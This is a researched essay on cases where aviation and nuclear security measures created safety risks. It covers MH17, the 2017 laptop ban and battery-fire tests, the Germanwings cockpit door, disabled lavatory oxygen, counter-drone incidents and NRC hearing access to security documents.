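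The rules gave nobody outside Ukraine a clear duty to intervene. Ukraine managed its own airspace, and Malaysia Airlines had followed the regulations in preparing the flight. The Netherlands, where the flight began, had no responsibility to advise Malaysia Airlines or its Dutch partner, KLM. At the safety investigators' request, ministers asked the committee that oversees the Dutch intelligence services to review what those services had known and shared. The arrangements were unsettled enough that the committee's questions, announced in CTIVD (2015), included whether the services had any legal duty concerning flight routes through foreign airspace.

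The Independent took the investigation to show a failure of communication, in which governments and intelligence officials knew the risks while airlines assumed that open airspace must be safe. The Dutch investigators were more cautious. Their chairman, Tjibbe Joustra, said that information about the danger had existed well before the crash and that Ukraine should have closed the airspace. He also said that Ukraine, other countries, airlines and international organisations had all underestimated the risk, and that "no-one thought about the risk to a civilian aircraft".

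If Joustra was right, sharing all the intelligence services' conclusions with airlines might not have helped, because the services had not concluded that airliners were at risk. A military analyst who learns that a transport plane has been shot down at high altitude will ask what it means for the war, while an airline's route planner will ask whether the airspace is open. Someone also needs to ask whether the same missile could hit an airliner, but in July 2014 no one was clearly responsible for doing so.

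### What changed after MH17

The crash led to several attempts to get threat information to airlines. In October 2014 the council of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, approved a programme of work on conflict zones. The following year, in *Buk surface-to-air missile system caused MH17 crash*, the Dutch Safety Board called on states, international organisations and airlines to exchange more information. It also urged them to watch how a conflict develops, including any increase in shooting from the ground, and asked airlines to account publicly for the routes they fly.

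The investigators returned to the subject in 2019 and found that states were sharing intelligence better, and that airlines were assessing risks more systematically and reacting sooner, according to the Daily Herald's *Airlines need better info before flying over conflict zones*. But they also found that countries with armed conflicts on their territory had changed very little about how they managed their airspace.

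Less than a year later, on 8 January 2020, a surface-to-air missile hit flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The crash prompted another Dutch inquiry, the Safety Board's *Safe flight routes*, into how states and airlines handle escalating conflicts. This second disaster suggests that airlines cannot rely on a state in conflict to close its airspace. The improvements in sharing may still have helped, since nobody can count the flights that airlines rerouted in time.

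### Sharing the precaution without the secret

Before both the Fukushima accident and the shooting down of MH17, officials treated a danger as a security matter, so information about it went first to people focused on attackers. The operators who could have reduced the harm did not learn what it meant for them. In Japan, a secrecy rule helped keep the information from operators, at least until 2009. In Ukraine, much of the information was already public, but nobody used the reports of military losses to warn airlines.

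Operators can often take a precaution without knowing the secret behind it. TEPCO needed to know that it should keep batteries and compressed air ready and practise using them, but not which parts of an American plant a hijacked aircraft could destroy. Similarly, an airline can avoid a missile without knowing how an intelligence service found it.

An outside adviser similarly recommended that the NRA, the regulator Japan created in 2012, be as open as possible about security and withhold only details that could reveal a vulnerability. For example, when the NRC finds a security failing at an American plant, it typically announces that it found a problem and that the plant has dealt with it, but does not describe the problem.

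People who receive an instruction without the reason for it cannot easily tell when it is inadequate. In its notice, Ukraine told airlines to stay above 32,000 feet. If it had also told them that missiles in the area could reach an airliner at cruising altitude, the airlines would have had good reason to doubt that 33,000 feet was safe.

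## Did the 2017 ban on laptops in aircraft cabins trade a bomb risk for a fire risk?

In March 2017 airlines received another security instruction with little explanation. Passengers flying to the United States from ten airports, mostly in the Middle East, had to put their laptops in checked bags instead of taking them into the cabin. The ban was meant to stop terrorists from blowing up an aircraft with a bomb hidden in a laptop. But laptops contain lithium batteries, which occasionally catch fire, and nobody can fight a fire in the baggage hold during a flight. The ban therefore traded one risk for another. It is harder to say whether the trade was a good one, because that depends on intelligence that the American government has not published.

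### Four months of restrictions

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the TSA, announced the restrictions on 21 March. DHS's *Fact Sheet* (2017) lists the airports as Amman, Cairo, Istanbul, Jeddah, Riyadh, Kuwait, Casablanca, Doha, Dubai and Abu Dhabi. The ban covered devices larger than a smartphone, including tablets, e-readers and cameras, but exempted necessary medical devices. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2017), calculated that the ban would affect about 350 flights a week, or 2% of international flights to the United States.

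Britain announced its own ban the same day. The Department for Transport's *Additional airline security measures on some routes travelling to the UK* banned phones, laptops and tablets larger than 16 × 9.3 × 1.5 cm from the cabin on flights from Turkey, Lebanon, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Tunisia. Unlike the American ban, it covered Lebanon and Tunisia but not Kuwait, Morocco, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates.

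DHS's *Q&A* (2017) cited intelligence that terrorists were trying to smuggle explosives in consumer goods. It mentioned a bomb in a soda can on an aircraft in Egypt in 2015 and a laptop bomb in Somalia in 2016. Airlines had 96 hours to comply, and the ban would last "indefinitely". None of the document's 36 answers mentions battery fires, though some deal with missed connections and damaged laptops.

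Safety warnings followed within two weeks. ICAO's *Portable Electronic Devices* (2017), a bulletin of 31 March, warned that a battery could overheat if someone left the device on or handled it roughly. The international rules already allowed laptops in checked bags, but ICAO's *Personal Electronic Devices in Checked Baggage* (2017) explained in April that those rules were based on the assumption that most passengers would keep their laptops in the cabin.

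EASA's 5 April bulletin, *Safety Precautions Regarding the Transport by air by passengers* (2017), advised airlines to tell passengers to switch devices off completely and protect them from damage. Some airlines were collecting laptops at the gate, and EASA recommended spreading them around the hold. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said in its announcement that reducing one risk must not lead to another.

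The TSA replied that it had "coordinated closely with the FAA" on the logistics of the ban and that airlines had information on how to handle the batteries, according to Al Arabiya's *Europe regulator says airlines' tech ban may compromise safety*. This suggests the two agencies discussed how to carry out the ban, but not that they compared the bomb risk with the fire risk before the TSA imposed it.

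For a time the United States seemed likely to extend the ban to flights from Europe (Jackman, *Evolving Threat and Mitigation*, 2017). Instead, on 28 June, DHS announced stricter security measures for all flights to the country. The ten airports could have the ban lifted by adopting them. On 20 July the department said passengers could again carry large devices in the cabin, but it declined to describe the new measures (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. ends airline laptop ban*, 2017).

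### How a battery fire behaves in the hold

A lithium battery catches fire through thermal runaway, in which heat inside a cell speeds up chemical reactions that release more heat. The FAA's *Safe Transport of PEDs in Transport Passenger Aircraft* (2017), a set of slides on portable electronic devices (PEDs), lists the causes as overcharging, discharging too fast, overheating, manufacturing defects and damage. The cell gives off a gas that is about 28% hydrogen and 23% carbon monoxide, both flammable. Unless something cools the battery, one cell can set off the next one.

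If a laptop catches fire in the cabin, somebody will usually notice the smoke. The crew can put out the flames, cool the battery with water and watch it in case it reignites. In the hold, they have to rely on the aircraft's fire protection, which in 2017 took one of two main forms. A Class C hold has a smoke detector and an extinguishing system that the pilots control, usually filled with halon gas. A Class D hold is sealed so that a fire runs out of oxygen, and has a flame-resistant lining but no halon.

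Halon suppresses flames well but cools poorly, so thermal runaway can continue after the flames have gone. The usual concentration also does not prevent a hydrogen explosion. Aircraft manufacturers told an ICAO working group in July 2017 that they had designed their halon systems for burning wood, cloth, paper, rubber and plastics. The systems suppress a fire until the aircraft lands but do not necessarily put it out. ICAO's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Cargo Safety Group (CSG)* (2017) adds that a suppressed fire can remain far above 200°C, hot enough to trigger thermal runaway in other lithium cells.

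An aerosol can in the same suitcase makes the fire much more dangerous. The burning battery heats the can until it bursts, and the flammable contents explode. Even if the explosion doesn't damage the aircraft's structure, it may dislodge the panels or lining that keep the halon in the hold, which can let the fire grow.

### The FAA's laptop tests

When the ban began, there was little research on laptop fires in checked bags, so the FAA's fire safety laboratory ran a series of tests. Researchers put a fully charged laptop in a packed suitcase and used a heater to force one battery cell into thermal runaway. Stubblefield (2017) reported ten of these tests to ICAO in *旅客和机组成员携带的便携式电子装置* ("Portable Electronic Devices Carried by Passengers and Crew").

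The first five suitcases contained clothes, shoes and similar belongings. In four of them, the fire stayed inside and went out by itself. The fifth burned completely, perhaps because the battery had made a hole in it that let in air.

For the sixth test, the researchers strapped a can of dry shampoo to the battery. The can exploded within 40 seconds, and the fire consumed the suitcase. Four more tests included dry shampoo, nail polish remover, hand sanitiser and rubbing alcohol. In three of these, a container burst and caused a large fire. The FAA's slides also show a test that Stubblefield did not count, in which a can of hairspray became very hot but did not explode. Including that test, there were explosions in four of the six tests with an aerosol.

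In a separate test, halon took about two minutes after release to reach an effective concentration inside a baggage container. Two of the cans exploded within 40 seconds of the fire starting, too soon for halon to help. The other two took more than five minutes to explode, so halon might have prevented those explosions.

The researchers also packed 36 laptops in bubble wrap and boxes, as one airline was doing with laptops it collected from passengers, and set one on fire in a simulated Class C hold. Every cell in its battery went into thermal runaway. The fire burned through the box and the lid of the box below, but the halon controlled it and no other battery ignited. Collecting laptops at the gate may therefore have been safer than leaving passengers to pack them, provided that staff checked they were off and wrapped them well. But in a later summary, *Hazards Associated with Personal Electronic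 Devices Placed in Checked Luggage*, the FAA researcher Summer thought that storing so many devices close together added to the danger.

From these tests the FAA judged how likely each kind of hold was to control a fire:

| Contents of the suitcase | Class C hold, with halon | Class D hold, without halon |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop without hazardous materials | Good | Fair to poor |
| Laptop with hazardous materials, such as an aerosol | Fair to poor | Poor |

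These ratings are expert judgements, not measured success rates. Stubblefield acknowledged that the government had not tested halon against a laptop fire inside a suitcase. The heater guaranteed that the battery would ignite, so the tests can't measure how often batteries ignite by themselves. Strapping the can to the battery also made an explosion more likely than in an ordinary suitcase.

EASA's *Safety Precautions Regarding the Transport by Air of Portable Electronic Devices* (2017), the December revision of its bulletin, adopted the FAA's ratings for bags with flammable materials and advised passengers not to pack laptops with aerosols or perfume. Its replacement, *Passenger and Crew Awareness on the Risks of Lithium Batteries* (2025), concludes from the same tests that there is a "low chance" that a hold's fire protection could contain such a fire. It describes the risk of an uncontrolled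 fire as very high in a Class D hold and significant in a Class C hold. This assessment applies only to laptops packed with materials such as cosmetics.

### When would the ban have been worthwhile?

The ban made a flight safer overall only if it reduced the chance of a bombing by more than it increased the chance of an uncontrolled fire. In symbols, the condition is:

fall in bomb risk per flight > N × p × q

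N is the number of devices moved to the hold, p is the chance that a given device ignites during the flight, and q is the chance that the hold fails to contain the fire. This counts a bombing and an uncontained fire as equally bad. It also leaves out the risk from the same batteries in the cabin, which should be much smaller because the crew can reach them.

Suppose the ban moves 200 devices into the hold, each has a 1 in 100 million chance of igniting, and the hold fails to contain one fire in ten. The added risk is:

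200 × 1/100,000,000 × 1/10 = 1/5,000,000

So there would be one uncontained fire in 5 million flights, or about one every 275 years at 350 flights a week. The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions. All these values for N, p and q are invented for illustration.

| Assumption (N = 200) | p | q | Flights per uncontained fire | Years per uncontained fire |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
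| Hold copes well | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 50 million | 2,750 |
| Hold sometimes fails | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 | 5 million | 275 |
| Hold often fails | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 | 1 million | 55 |
| Hold often fails and more batteries ignite | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 | 100,000 | 5.5 |

Suppose there was a 2% chance each year that someone would destroy an aircraft on these routes with a laptop bomb, and that the ban would halve it. The ban would then save one aircraft a century on average. That would justify the added fire risk in the first two rows but not in the last two. Two officials could therefore agree about the bomb risk and still disagree about the ban, because one of them was more worried about fires involving hairspray.

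The value of p is uncertain, but it may lie within the table's range. According to ICAO's report, manufacturers design fire suppression for about one hold fire in 10 million flight hours. The FAA and EASA each estimated that moving large devices out of cabins would increase potential hold fires roughly tenfold. If that increase applied to a 12-hour flight with 200 extra devices, p would be about 1 in 20 million. This is a rough check because it combines a design assumption with estimates for whole fleets.

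### Who had the numbers?

No single agency had all the information needed for this comparison. DHS, the TSA and the intelligence agencies had the evidence about bombs. They would have had to estimate both the chance of an attack and how much the ban would reduce it. They have published neither estimate, and it is unclear whether they made either.

Airlines were best placed to count the devices, N, but the ICAO group was still asking them and governments for figures in July. The FAA and EASA could estimate p from their records of battery incidents. The FAA predicted about five hold fires a year on American-registered aircraft if all the devices normally carried in cabins moved to the hold. EASA predicted five to ten incidents a year for European operators. Both forecasts cover far more flights than the ban did. In September, Stubblefield wrote that an accurate analysis of the probabilities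 was "not possible" with the available data, so the FAA evidently did not consider its own estimate very reliable.

The best evidence on q comes from tests that the FAA's fire laboratory ran after the ban began. Even if the TSA consulted the FAA as closely as it claimed in March, it would not have learned how a laptop fire behaves in a suitcase, because the FAA did not yet know.

The ban also put more batteries in the holds of flights it did not cover. The TSA recommended that passengers changing planes at one of the ten airports check their devices at the start of the journey. Those devices travelled in the hold on the flight into that airport too, sometimes on a different type of aircraft. A full comparison would have to include these flights, where the ban increased the fire risk without necessarily reducing the bomb risk.

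### The case for moving laptops anyway

The bomb threat was real. In February 2016 a suspected suicide bomber set off a laptop bomb beside the window of an airliner leaving Mogadishu. The explosion blew him out of the aircraft, which survived. An ICAO paper quoted in SBS News' *UN agency seeks guidance on laptop ban* said hidden bombs had been the greatest security risk to commercial aircraft "for some years".

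Checking a laptop could reduce the risk of a bombing in two ways. Security experts told Al Arabiya that checked bags go through more screening for explosives, and that a bomber cannot position a device against the cabin wall if it is in the hold. The ban also took effect within days, whereas ICAO's security experts acknowledged that new screening equipment takes a long time to introduce. If DHS had good evidence of a plot, it could reasonably accept a small fire risk while airports improved their screening. On the illustrative figures, the ban would not have needed to prevent many bombings to be worthwhile.

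But the ban would not stop a bomb with a timer if the screeners missed it. Attackers could also fly from another airport or hide the explosives in something else, as they had already done with shoes, printers and underwear. ICAO's security experts concluded in July that measures against hidden bombs should cover all kinds of concealment, not only electronic devices. The screening that replaced the ban was closer to this advice and avoided moving the batteries. That makes the ban easier to defend as a temporary measure than as the indefinite one DHS announced.

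### Did the ban cause any fires?

In their reports on the ban, the FAA, EASA and ICAO did not attribute any fire to it. Stubblefield counted one incident in the hold involving a large device between May 2016 and May 2017, compared with 25 in cabins involving devices of any size. That period includes the first two months of the ban, but he did not link the hold incident to the ban. The higher fire risk was therefore a prediction based on incident records and laboratory tests.

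The absence of a fire is only weak evidence about whether the trade was a good one. The American ban covered roughly 6,000 flights, and even in the worst row of the table, only 0.06 uncontained fires would be expected over that many flights. The absence of a bombing is equally weak evidence that the ban worked.

The tests changed the FAA's advice. In a notice dated 17 July 2017, *The Transportation of Portable Electronic Devices (PED) in Checked Baggage*, the FAA told airlines that laptops should travel in the cabin. Three days later DHS announced the end of the ban, which had required laptops to go in checked bags. The ICAO group recommended allowing devices in checked bags only with the airline's approval, and the FAA proposed such a rule for large devices. ICAO's dangerous goods panel discussed the matter in October but decided to wait for guidance from ICAO's council, according to the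 Flight Safety Foundation. Some members had wanted immediate action because they considered even a remote chance of losing an aircraft too high.

A government imposing a similar ban today would need new fire estimates. EASA reported in 2025 that passengers typically travel with four or five electronic devices each, more than before, so a ban might move more batteries into the hold. But European rules required airlines to convert the Class D holds of certain larger aircraft by August 2023, which should make an uncontained fire on those aircraft less likely.

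## Where else have aviation security measures endangered flights?

Nobody has linked the laptop ban to a fire, but other aviation security measures have caused documented harm. A cockpit door built to stop hijackers kept a captain out while his co-pilot flew the aircraft into a mountain. In 2011 the FAA required airlines to disable emergency oxygen in lavatories because it believed the equipment could help an attacker. More recently, anti-drone equipment has set off false collision alarms near Washington and led the FAA to close the airspace over El Paso, Texas.

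### A stronger cockpit door

Until 2001, manufacturers designed cockpit doors mainly to give pilots privacy, as the FAA acknowledged two months after the September 11 attacks. In the law that created the TSA, Congress ordered the FAA to make airlines strengthen these doors and keep them locked in flight, and to issue the rule without first asking for public comments.

The FAA's rule *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002) requires the flightdeck door to withstand blows of 300 joules, 50% more than the highest level in an existing American standard for secure doors. The door must also stop handgun bullets and grenade shrapnel. The FAA wanted it to delay a determined intruder until somebody could take other action, and did not expect it to keep him out forever.

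The FAA did consider safety. Air has to be able to pass the door if the cabin suddenly loses pressure, and the pilots must be able to get out after a crash. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, recounts that an American government team that included aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants found the safety risks small compared with the risk of someone forcing their way into the cockpit, and that the FAA agreed.

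After the rule took effect, 32 commenters responded. One asked how flight attendants would get in if the pilots became incapacitated. The FAA answered in *Security Considerations on the Flightdeck of Transport Category Airplanes* (2005) that airlines already had approved procedures for opening the door, and it made no change. Two commenters had written to the FAA privately because their points were sensitive, and the FAA left those points out of its published reply, so outsiders cannot tell whether either commenter warned about a threat from inside the cockpit.

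### Germanwings flight 9525

The cockpit door lock on the Germanwings aircraft, an Airbus A320, had to open for the crew if both pilots were unconscious, but stay shut if a hijacker forced a flight attendant to reveal the code.

Someone who wants to enter the cockpit types a normal code on a keypad outside, which sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. The pilots can look at a camera picture and release the door or leave it locked. If they don't respond, the person outside can type an emergency code. The buzzer then sounds for 15 seconds, and if the pilots still do nothing, the door unlocks for 5 seconds. During those 15 seconds, a pilot can cancel the request by moving a switch to LOCK, which also disables the keypad for 5 minutes. The pilot can select LOCK again any number of times.

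The lock is thus designed on the assumption that pilots who don't respond need help, and that pilots who deliberately refuse entry are keeping out a threat. A conscious pilot makes the final decision about whether the door opens.

On 24 March 2015, flight 9525 was on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The captain left the cockpit soon after the aircraft reached its cruising height of 38,000 feet. The BEA reconstructed the rest from the flight recorders:

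| Time after the captain left | Event |
|---:|---|
| 29 seconds | The co-pilot sets the autopilot to descend to 100 feet |
| 3 min 23 s | An air traffic controller calls and gets no answer |
| 4 min 7 s | The buzzer sounds for one second |
| 4 min 40 s | The first of four interphone calls |
| 5 min 8 s | Someone begins knocking on the door |
| 9 min 6 s | Violent blows on the door begin |
| 10 min 42 s | The aircraft hits the ground |

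Everyone on board died. The plane crashed only six and a half minutes after the buzzer, so a single use of the LOCK setting could have blocked the keypad for most of that time. The people outside could not break the door down. A door that delays hijackers for several minutes also delays rescuers for that long, as with the locked doors in a nuclear plant.

The BEA concluded that the co-pilot had acted deliberately while suffering from a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, and that the system of medical checks, which relied partly on pilots reporting their own illness, had failed to stop him from flying. It did not blame the crash on the door. Most of its recommendations therefore dealt with medical care, confidentiality and support for pilots.

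### Did the door rules overlook pilots?

According to the BEA, the people who wrote the door rules assumed that the threat came from outside the cockpit and did not fully consider a threat from inside, either at first or when they later refined the rules. They had planned for pilots who fell ill, but otherwise assumed that the security threat outweighed safety concerns.

There had been some warning before the Germanwings crash. The BEA listed earlier crashes that pilots had caused, or may have caused, deliberately. In October 1999, two years before the September 11 attacks, the relief co-pilot of an EgyptAir Boeing 767 was alone in the cockpit when he put the aircraft into a dive. The captain got back in and tried to pull up, but the aircraft crashed, killing 217 people. Investigators could not determine the co-pilot's reasons. In November 2013, a captain of the Mozambican airline LAM was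 alone in the cockpit when the autopilot was set to descend to the ground. The voice recorder picked up repeated knocking from people trying to get in before the crash, which killed 33 people. It happened 16 months before the Germanwings crash and closely resembled it.

The EgyptAir crash also shows that an open door would not necessarily have saved flight 9525. The captain might have got in with minutes to spare, but he might still have had to overpower the co-pilot. He would have had a better chance inside the cockpit than outside it, but nobody can say how much better.

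The BEA considered several ways to let a pilot back into the cockpit, including fingerprint readers, a key that the pilot takes when leaving, and a lavatory inside the protected area. It found that each either weakened security or added cost with little or no security benefit. Because it judged an attack by passengers to be a greater threat than another crash of this kind, it recommended no change to the door.

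The BEA relied on judgement and did not estimate how many hijackings the doors had prevented, which would be hard to do. Its conclusion is still reasonable, because the Germanwings and LAM crashes killed 183 people in total, and one successful hijacking on the scale of September 11 could kill many more.

### Two people in the cockpit

Regulators changed the procedure instead. Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines always keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit, or take equivalent measures. When one pilot goes to the lavatory, a flight attendant can take the empty place and open the door in an emergency. The BEA thought another person's presence might also interrupt a suicidal pilot's train of thought.

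But this arrangement lets another person into the cockpit, which the stronger doors were supposed to prevent. An EASA task force looked for evidence of harm and found none, even though airlines in many countries already followed the practice. In July 2015 it advised keeping the recommendation and evaluating it after a year. A German task force took the same view in November, although the pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested that the rule could be abolished.

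The BEA was also cautious about the two-person rule. It accepted that the rule might help but wanted airlines to assess the security risk and the training that flight attendants would need. It also noted that some pilots had crashed aircraft with another pilot beside them. When the BEA reported in March 2016, the rule was still a European recommendation that regulators had promised to re-examine.

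The FAA has since required new airliners to have a second barrier that protects the cockpit while the door is open, according to HSToday. The barrier is another defence against passengers, and the BEA had already concluded that one airline's version, a panel that closes off the area around the lavatory, would not have prevented the Germanwings crash.

### Lavatories without oxygen

The FAA had emergency oxygen in airliner lavatories disabled, knowing that this made passengers less safe in one respect. Many airliners use chemical generators that produce emergency oxygen when activated. The FAA learned that the generators in lavatories created a security vulnerability, and the TSA and the FBI confirmed it. The US Department of Transportation's public summary mentioned only a design hazard. *Secret AD Disables Lavatory Oxygen*, an article in the trade publication AVweb, reported speculation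 that terrorists might misuse the generators.

On 10 February 2011 the FAA sent airlines a secret airworthiness directive, a compulsory order to correct an unsafe aircraft. It covered about 6,000 aircraft. Mechanics had to remove the generators or run them until they were empty, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Various Transport Category Airplanes* (2012). The FAA published the order on 8 March and only then invited comments.

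Although the plan was secret, the FAA discussed it with four large manufacturers and with other countries that design airliners, according to an FAA notice. The agency also briefed the security directors of several trade associations and labour groups before acting.

The order left airlines in breach of the FAA's safety rules, which require two oxygen masks in every lavatory in case an adult is helping a child. On aircraft that fly above 30,000 feet, the masks must drop automatically when the cabin loses pressure. Anyone in a lavatory during a decompression would have had no oxygen within reach. To end the breach, the FAA issued a second rule, *Lavatory Oxygen Systems* (2011), which exempted the airlines from the requirement and made them remove the useless masks.

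This rule also skipped the usual public comment period. The FAA told the White House's Office of Management and Budget about it but did not follow the normal coordination procedure for significant rules, because it considered the matter an emergency.

### The FAA's estimate of the risk

Unlike DHS with the laptop ban, the FAA published an estimate of the safety risk it was creating. It relied on an advisory committee's study of 2,800 occasions over 40 years when passengers or crew had needed emergency oxygen. Most were failures of the pressurisation system. The FAA set these aside as less critical, because they tend to cause slower losses of pressure or come to light at lower altitudes. Other causes led to a need for oxygen about once in 100 million flight hours. The agency did not know how often lavatories were occupied, so it assumed half the time:

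1/100,000,000 × 1/2 = 1/200,000,000 per flight hour

If each of the 6,000 aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, they would fly 18 million hours in total. By the FAA's figure, someone in a lavatory would then need oxygen about once in 11 years. The FAA expected to restore the oxygen in two to four years, so probably nobody would need it in the meantime.

The estimate has weaknesses, but the risk was small on any plausible assumption. The FAA's figures give a typical wide-body aircraft ten lavatories, so one decompression could endanger several people at once. The agency also noted that nobody in the 2,800 cases had died from lack of oxygen, but passengers on those flights generally had masks, so this is weak evidence of what happens without them. Even if at least one lavatory is always occupied, the chance that someone is in a lavatory during a decompression only doubles.

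The FAA concluded that the "slight increase" in risk to a few people was worth accepting to remove a greater security risk. It gave no figure for the security risk, so an outsider could check only one side of the comparison.

Restoring the oxygen took years, longer than removing it. The FAA made its secret directive public after a month, and set up a committee to find a way to restore the supply without recreating the vulnerability. In February 2012 the agency proposed replacing the directive, and that June it published the final version, FAA (2012), as a step towards restoring the supply. It was still developing further rules in 2013.

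### False collision alarms near Washington

On 1 March 2025, pilots approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received warnings of aircraft that were not there. The warnings came from the collision avoidance system, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend if one gets too close. A pilot who obeys a false alert may fly towards a real aircraft, and after several false alerts may ignore the next one. About a month earlier, an army helicopter and an airliner had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people.

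The FAA and Senator Ted Cruz attributed the false cockpit alerts to a test of counter-drone equipment by the Secret Service and the Navy (Shepardson, 2025, *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*). Cruz said the Navy had apparently used the same radio band as the collision avoidance system, although the FAA had warned both agencies against it. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's acting head confirmed this account when Cruz questioned him at a Senate hearing. The Secret Service denied involvement (Flying, *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*).

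In a letter about the incident, House Transportation Committee Democrats wrote that the Secret Service had coordinated with the FAA beforehand, but that the FAA found it had then operated the system outside the agreed requirements. The FAA had assessed the danger correctly, but its advice failed because the operators did not follow it.

### A laser near El Paso

Late on 10 February 2026, the FAA ordered the airspace around El Paso closed for ten days, but reopened it within hours. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. The Transportation Secretary said the authorities had dealt with a Mexican cartel's drone.

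Unnamed officials gave a different account. One told NPR (*El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026) that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of DHS, use a high-energy laser against a suspected drone. The target appears to have been a party balloon. According to the press accounts collected in The Week's *El Paso airspace closure tied to FAA-Pentagon standoff*, the FAA worried that such a laser could temporarily blind pilots. The FAA was due to discuss the risk with the Pentagon on 20 February, but CBP used the laser before then.

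The Pentagon disputes that anything went wrong. In Roll Call's *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure* (2026), Mark Ditlevson, a senior homeland defence official, said the Pentagon and the FAA had shared technical data for 14 months. He also said the law required the Pentagon to coordinate with the FAA but not to get its approval, and that it had notified the FAA before firing. Senator Tim Kaine replied that, according to reports, the notice had come only minutes before. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said coordination had failed but allowed that the FAA might have made the mistake.

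If Ditlevson is right about the law, the FAA could not forbid the laser but could keep aircraft away from it, which would help explain the closure. There is no public evidence that the beam endangered any particular flight, so the known harm came from the closure.

A second mix-up followed within weeks. Lawmakers said the military had used a laser to bring down the border agency's own drone, and the FAA closed more airspace near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*). In March, the FAA and the Pentagon agreed to test lasers in New Mexico (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*).

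Congress had made such incidents more likely. Two months before the closure, it agreed to let more law enforcement agencies bring down drones if they had proper training, according to The Independent's *What to know about the counter drone technology that triggered the closure*. In June 2026, Representative Gabe Vasquez proposed amendments that would require the Pentagon to report on its coordination with DHS (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

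### What could have prevented the harm?

Better communication between agencies would probably not have changed the cockpit doors. The team that advised the FAA already included designers, pilots and flight attendants. They planned for an unconscious pilot and for an attacker outside the door, but not for a pilot who would use the lock against his own crew. To find that problem, somebody had to ask how a person could misuse the security measure itself. The EgyptAir crash gave them a reason to ask, and after the LAM crash regulators could study a case in which a pilot had been locked out.

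The FAA had already identified the danger from the counter-drone equipment, so it needed more authority rather than more information. Congress could require FAA approval before anyone uses a laser or a jammer near an airport. Waiting for approval at the moment of firing might be too slow against a real attack, but the FAA could approve equipment, frequencies and locations in advance. Merging the FAA with the TSA would not have solved the problem, because the Navy, the Secret Service and the border agency would have remained outside the merged regulator.

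In the case of the lavatory order, one agency weighed the two risks, consulted others and planned to reverse the measure, so the problem was not an overlooked danger or a failure to coordinate. The agency may well have made the right choice. But passengers had to trust its word on the security risk, because the few outsiders it briefed could not publish what they had heard.

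## Who may see security evidence when a nuclear plant is licensed?

People who live near an American nuclear plant can sometimes see part of the evidence about its security, whereas airline passengers could not check the security reason for the lavatory order. Anyone whose interests a licence may affect can ask the NRC for a hearing. The NRC has procedures for showing restricted documents to objectors' lawyers and experts, but it doesn't have to use them in every case. In 1980 it let representatives of a local group see a version of the security plan for Diablo Canyon, a plant on the California coast. In 2008 it refused the same group access to the restricted documents behind an assessment of terrorist attacks.

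### Levels of secrecy

The NRC handles three levels of restricted information. Aviation's SSI is similar to the middle one.

| Category | Typical contents | Vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | Intelligence about possible attackers | Government security clearance |
| SGI | Guard positions, alarm layouts, plans for responding to an attack | Fingerprints, FBI criminal records check, background check |
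| Other sensitive unclassified material | Trade secrets, some security-related details of a plant | Usually none, but the reader signs a non-disclosure agreement |
| SSI (aviation) | Screening procedures, airport and airline security programmes | In court cases, a criminal records check and a terrorism check |

To see a classified document or SGI, a person must be vetted as trustworthy and also have a "need to know", which is a reason to read that particular document. Under SGI rules that the NRC adopted in 2008, a person in a hearing must need the document for a specific challenge and have the skills to use it. Whoever produced the document usually decides this first, and the hearing officer settles any dispute. The rule can be difficult for objectors, because they have to explain why they need a document they haven't read.

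If they succeed, the hearing officer can issue a protective order, which names the people who may read the document and sets the conditions. Readers typically promise in writing to keep the contents secret and use them only in the case. The parties then discuss the document in a closed session, and the hearing officer publishes a ruling without the restricted parts. *Initial Brief for Petitioner* (Curran, Spielberg and Fraser, 2009), written by lawyers for the Diablo Canyon objectors, reports that an NRC licensing board began such a closed hearing in 2004 on the security plan for the Catawba nuclear plant and issued a redacted ruling.

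In aviation, the TSA decides what counts as sensitive security information (SSI). Since 2006, a party to a civil case in federal district court has been able to ask the judge for access to it. The party must show that it has a substantial need for the information and could not get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. The judge rules on that need and sets the terms of access. The government vets the person who would see the information, and can block access by showing that it would put the nation at risk.

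That judge works outside the agency that wants to keep the secret. The NRC's hearing officers, by contrast, are part of the NRC, and its commissioners can overrule them. Objectors can challenge the commissioners' decision in court, but courts give the NRC wide discretion over how it runs its hearings.

### The security plan in 1980

In 1980 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) was seeking licences for Diablo Canyon's two reactors. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, one of the groups that later petitioned for the rule on safety-security conflicts, had intervened in the case. In April an NRC appeal board ordered PG&E to give a sanitised copy of the plant's security plan to the group's lawyers and expert witness, once they had signed an affidavit of non-disclosure.

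Both sides appealed to the commissioners. PG&E argued that the plan would be best protected if as few people as possible saw it, and it doubted that one of the lawyers would keep his promise. The group objected to a clause in the affidavit that would have stopped its representatives from publicly discussing protected information, even if they had learned it outside the case or somebody else had already published it.

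The commissioners sided with the group on both points in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order CLI-80-24* (1980). They noted that objectors may challenge a plant's security arrangements and that NRC rules allowed sharing sensitive information under a protective order. They considered it sufficient assurance that the lawyer had given his word and could lose his licence to practise if he broke it.

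They also struck out the disputed clause as unconstitutional. The group's representatives could discuss what they had learned from other sources, but they could not use the plan to confirm or deny it. Without that condition, someone who had read the plan could reveal a secret by telling a reporter that a rumour was true.

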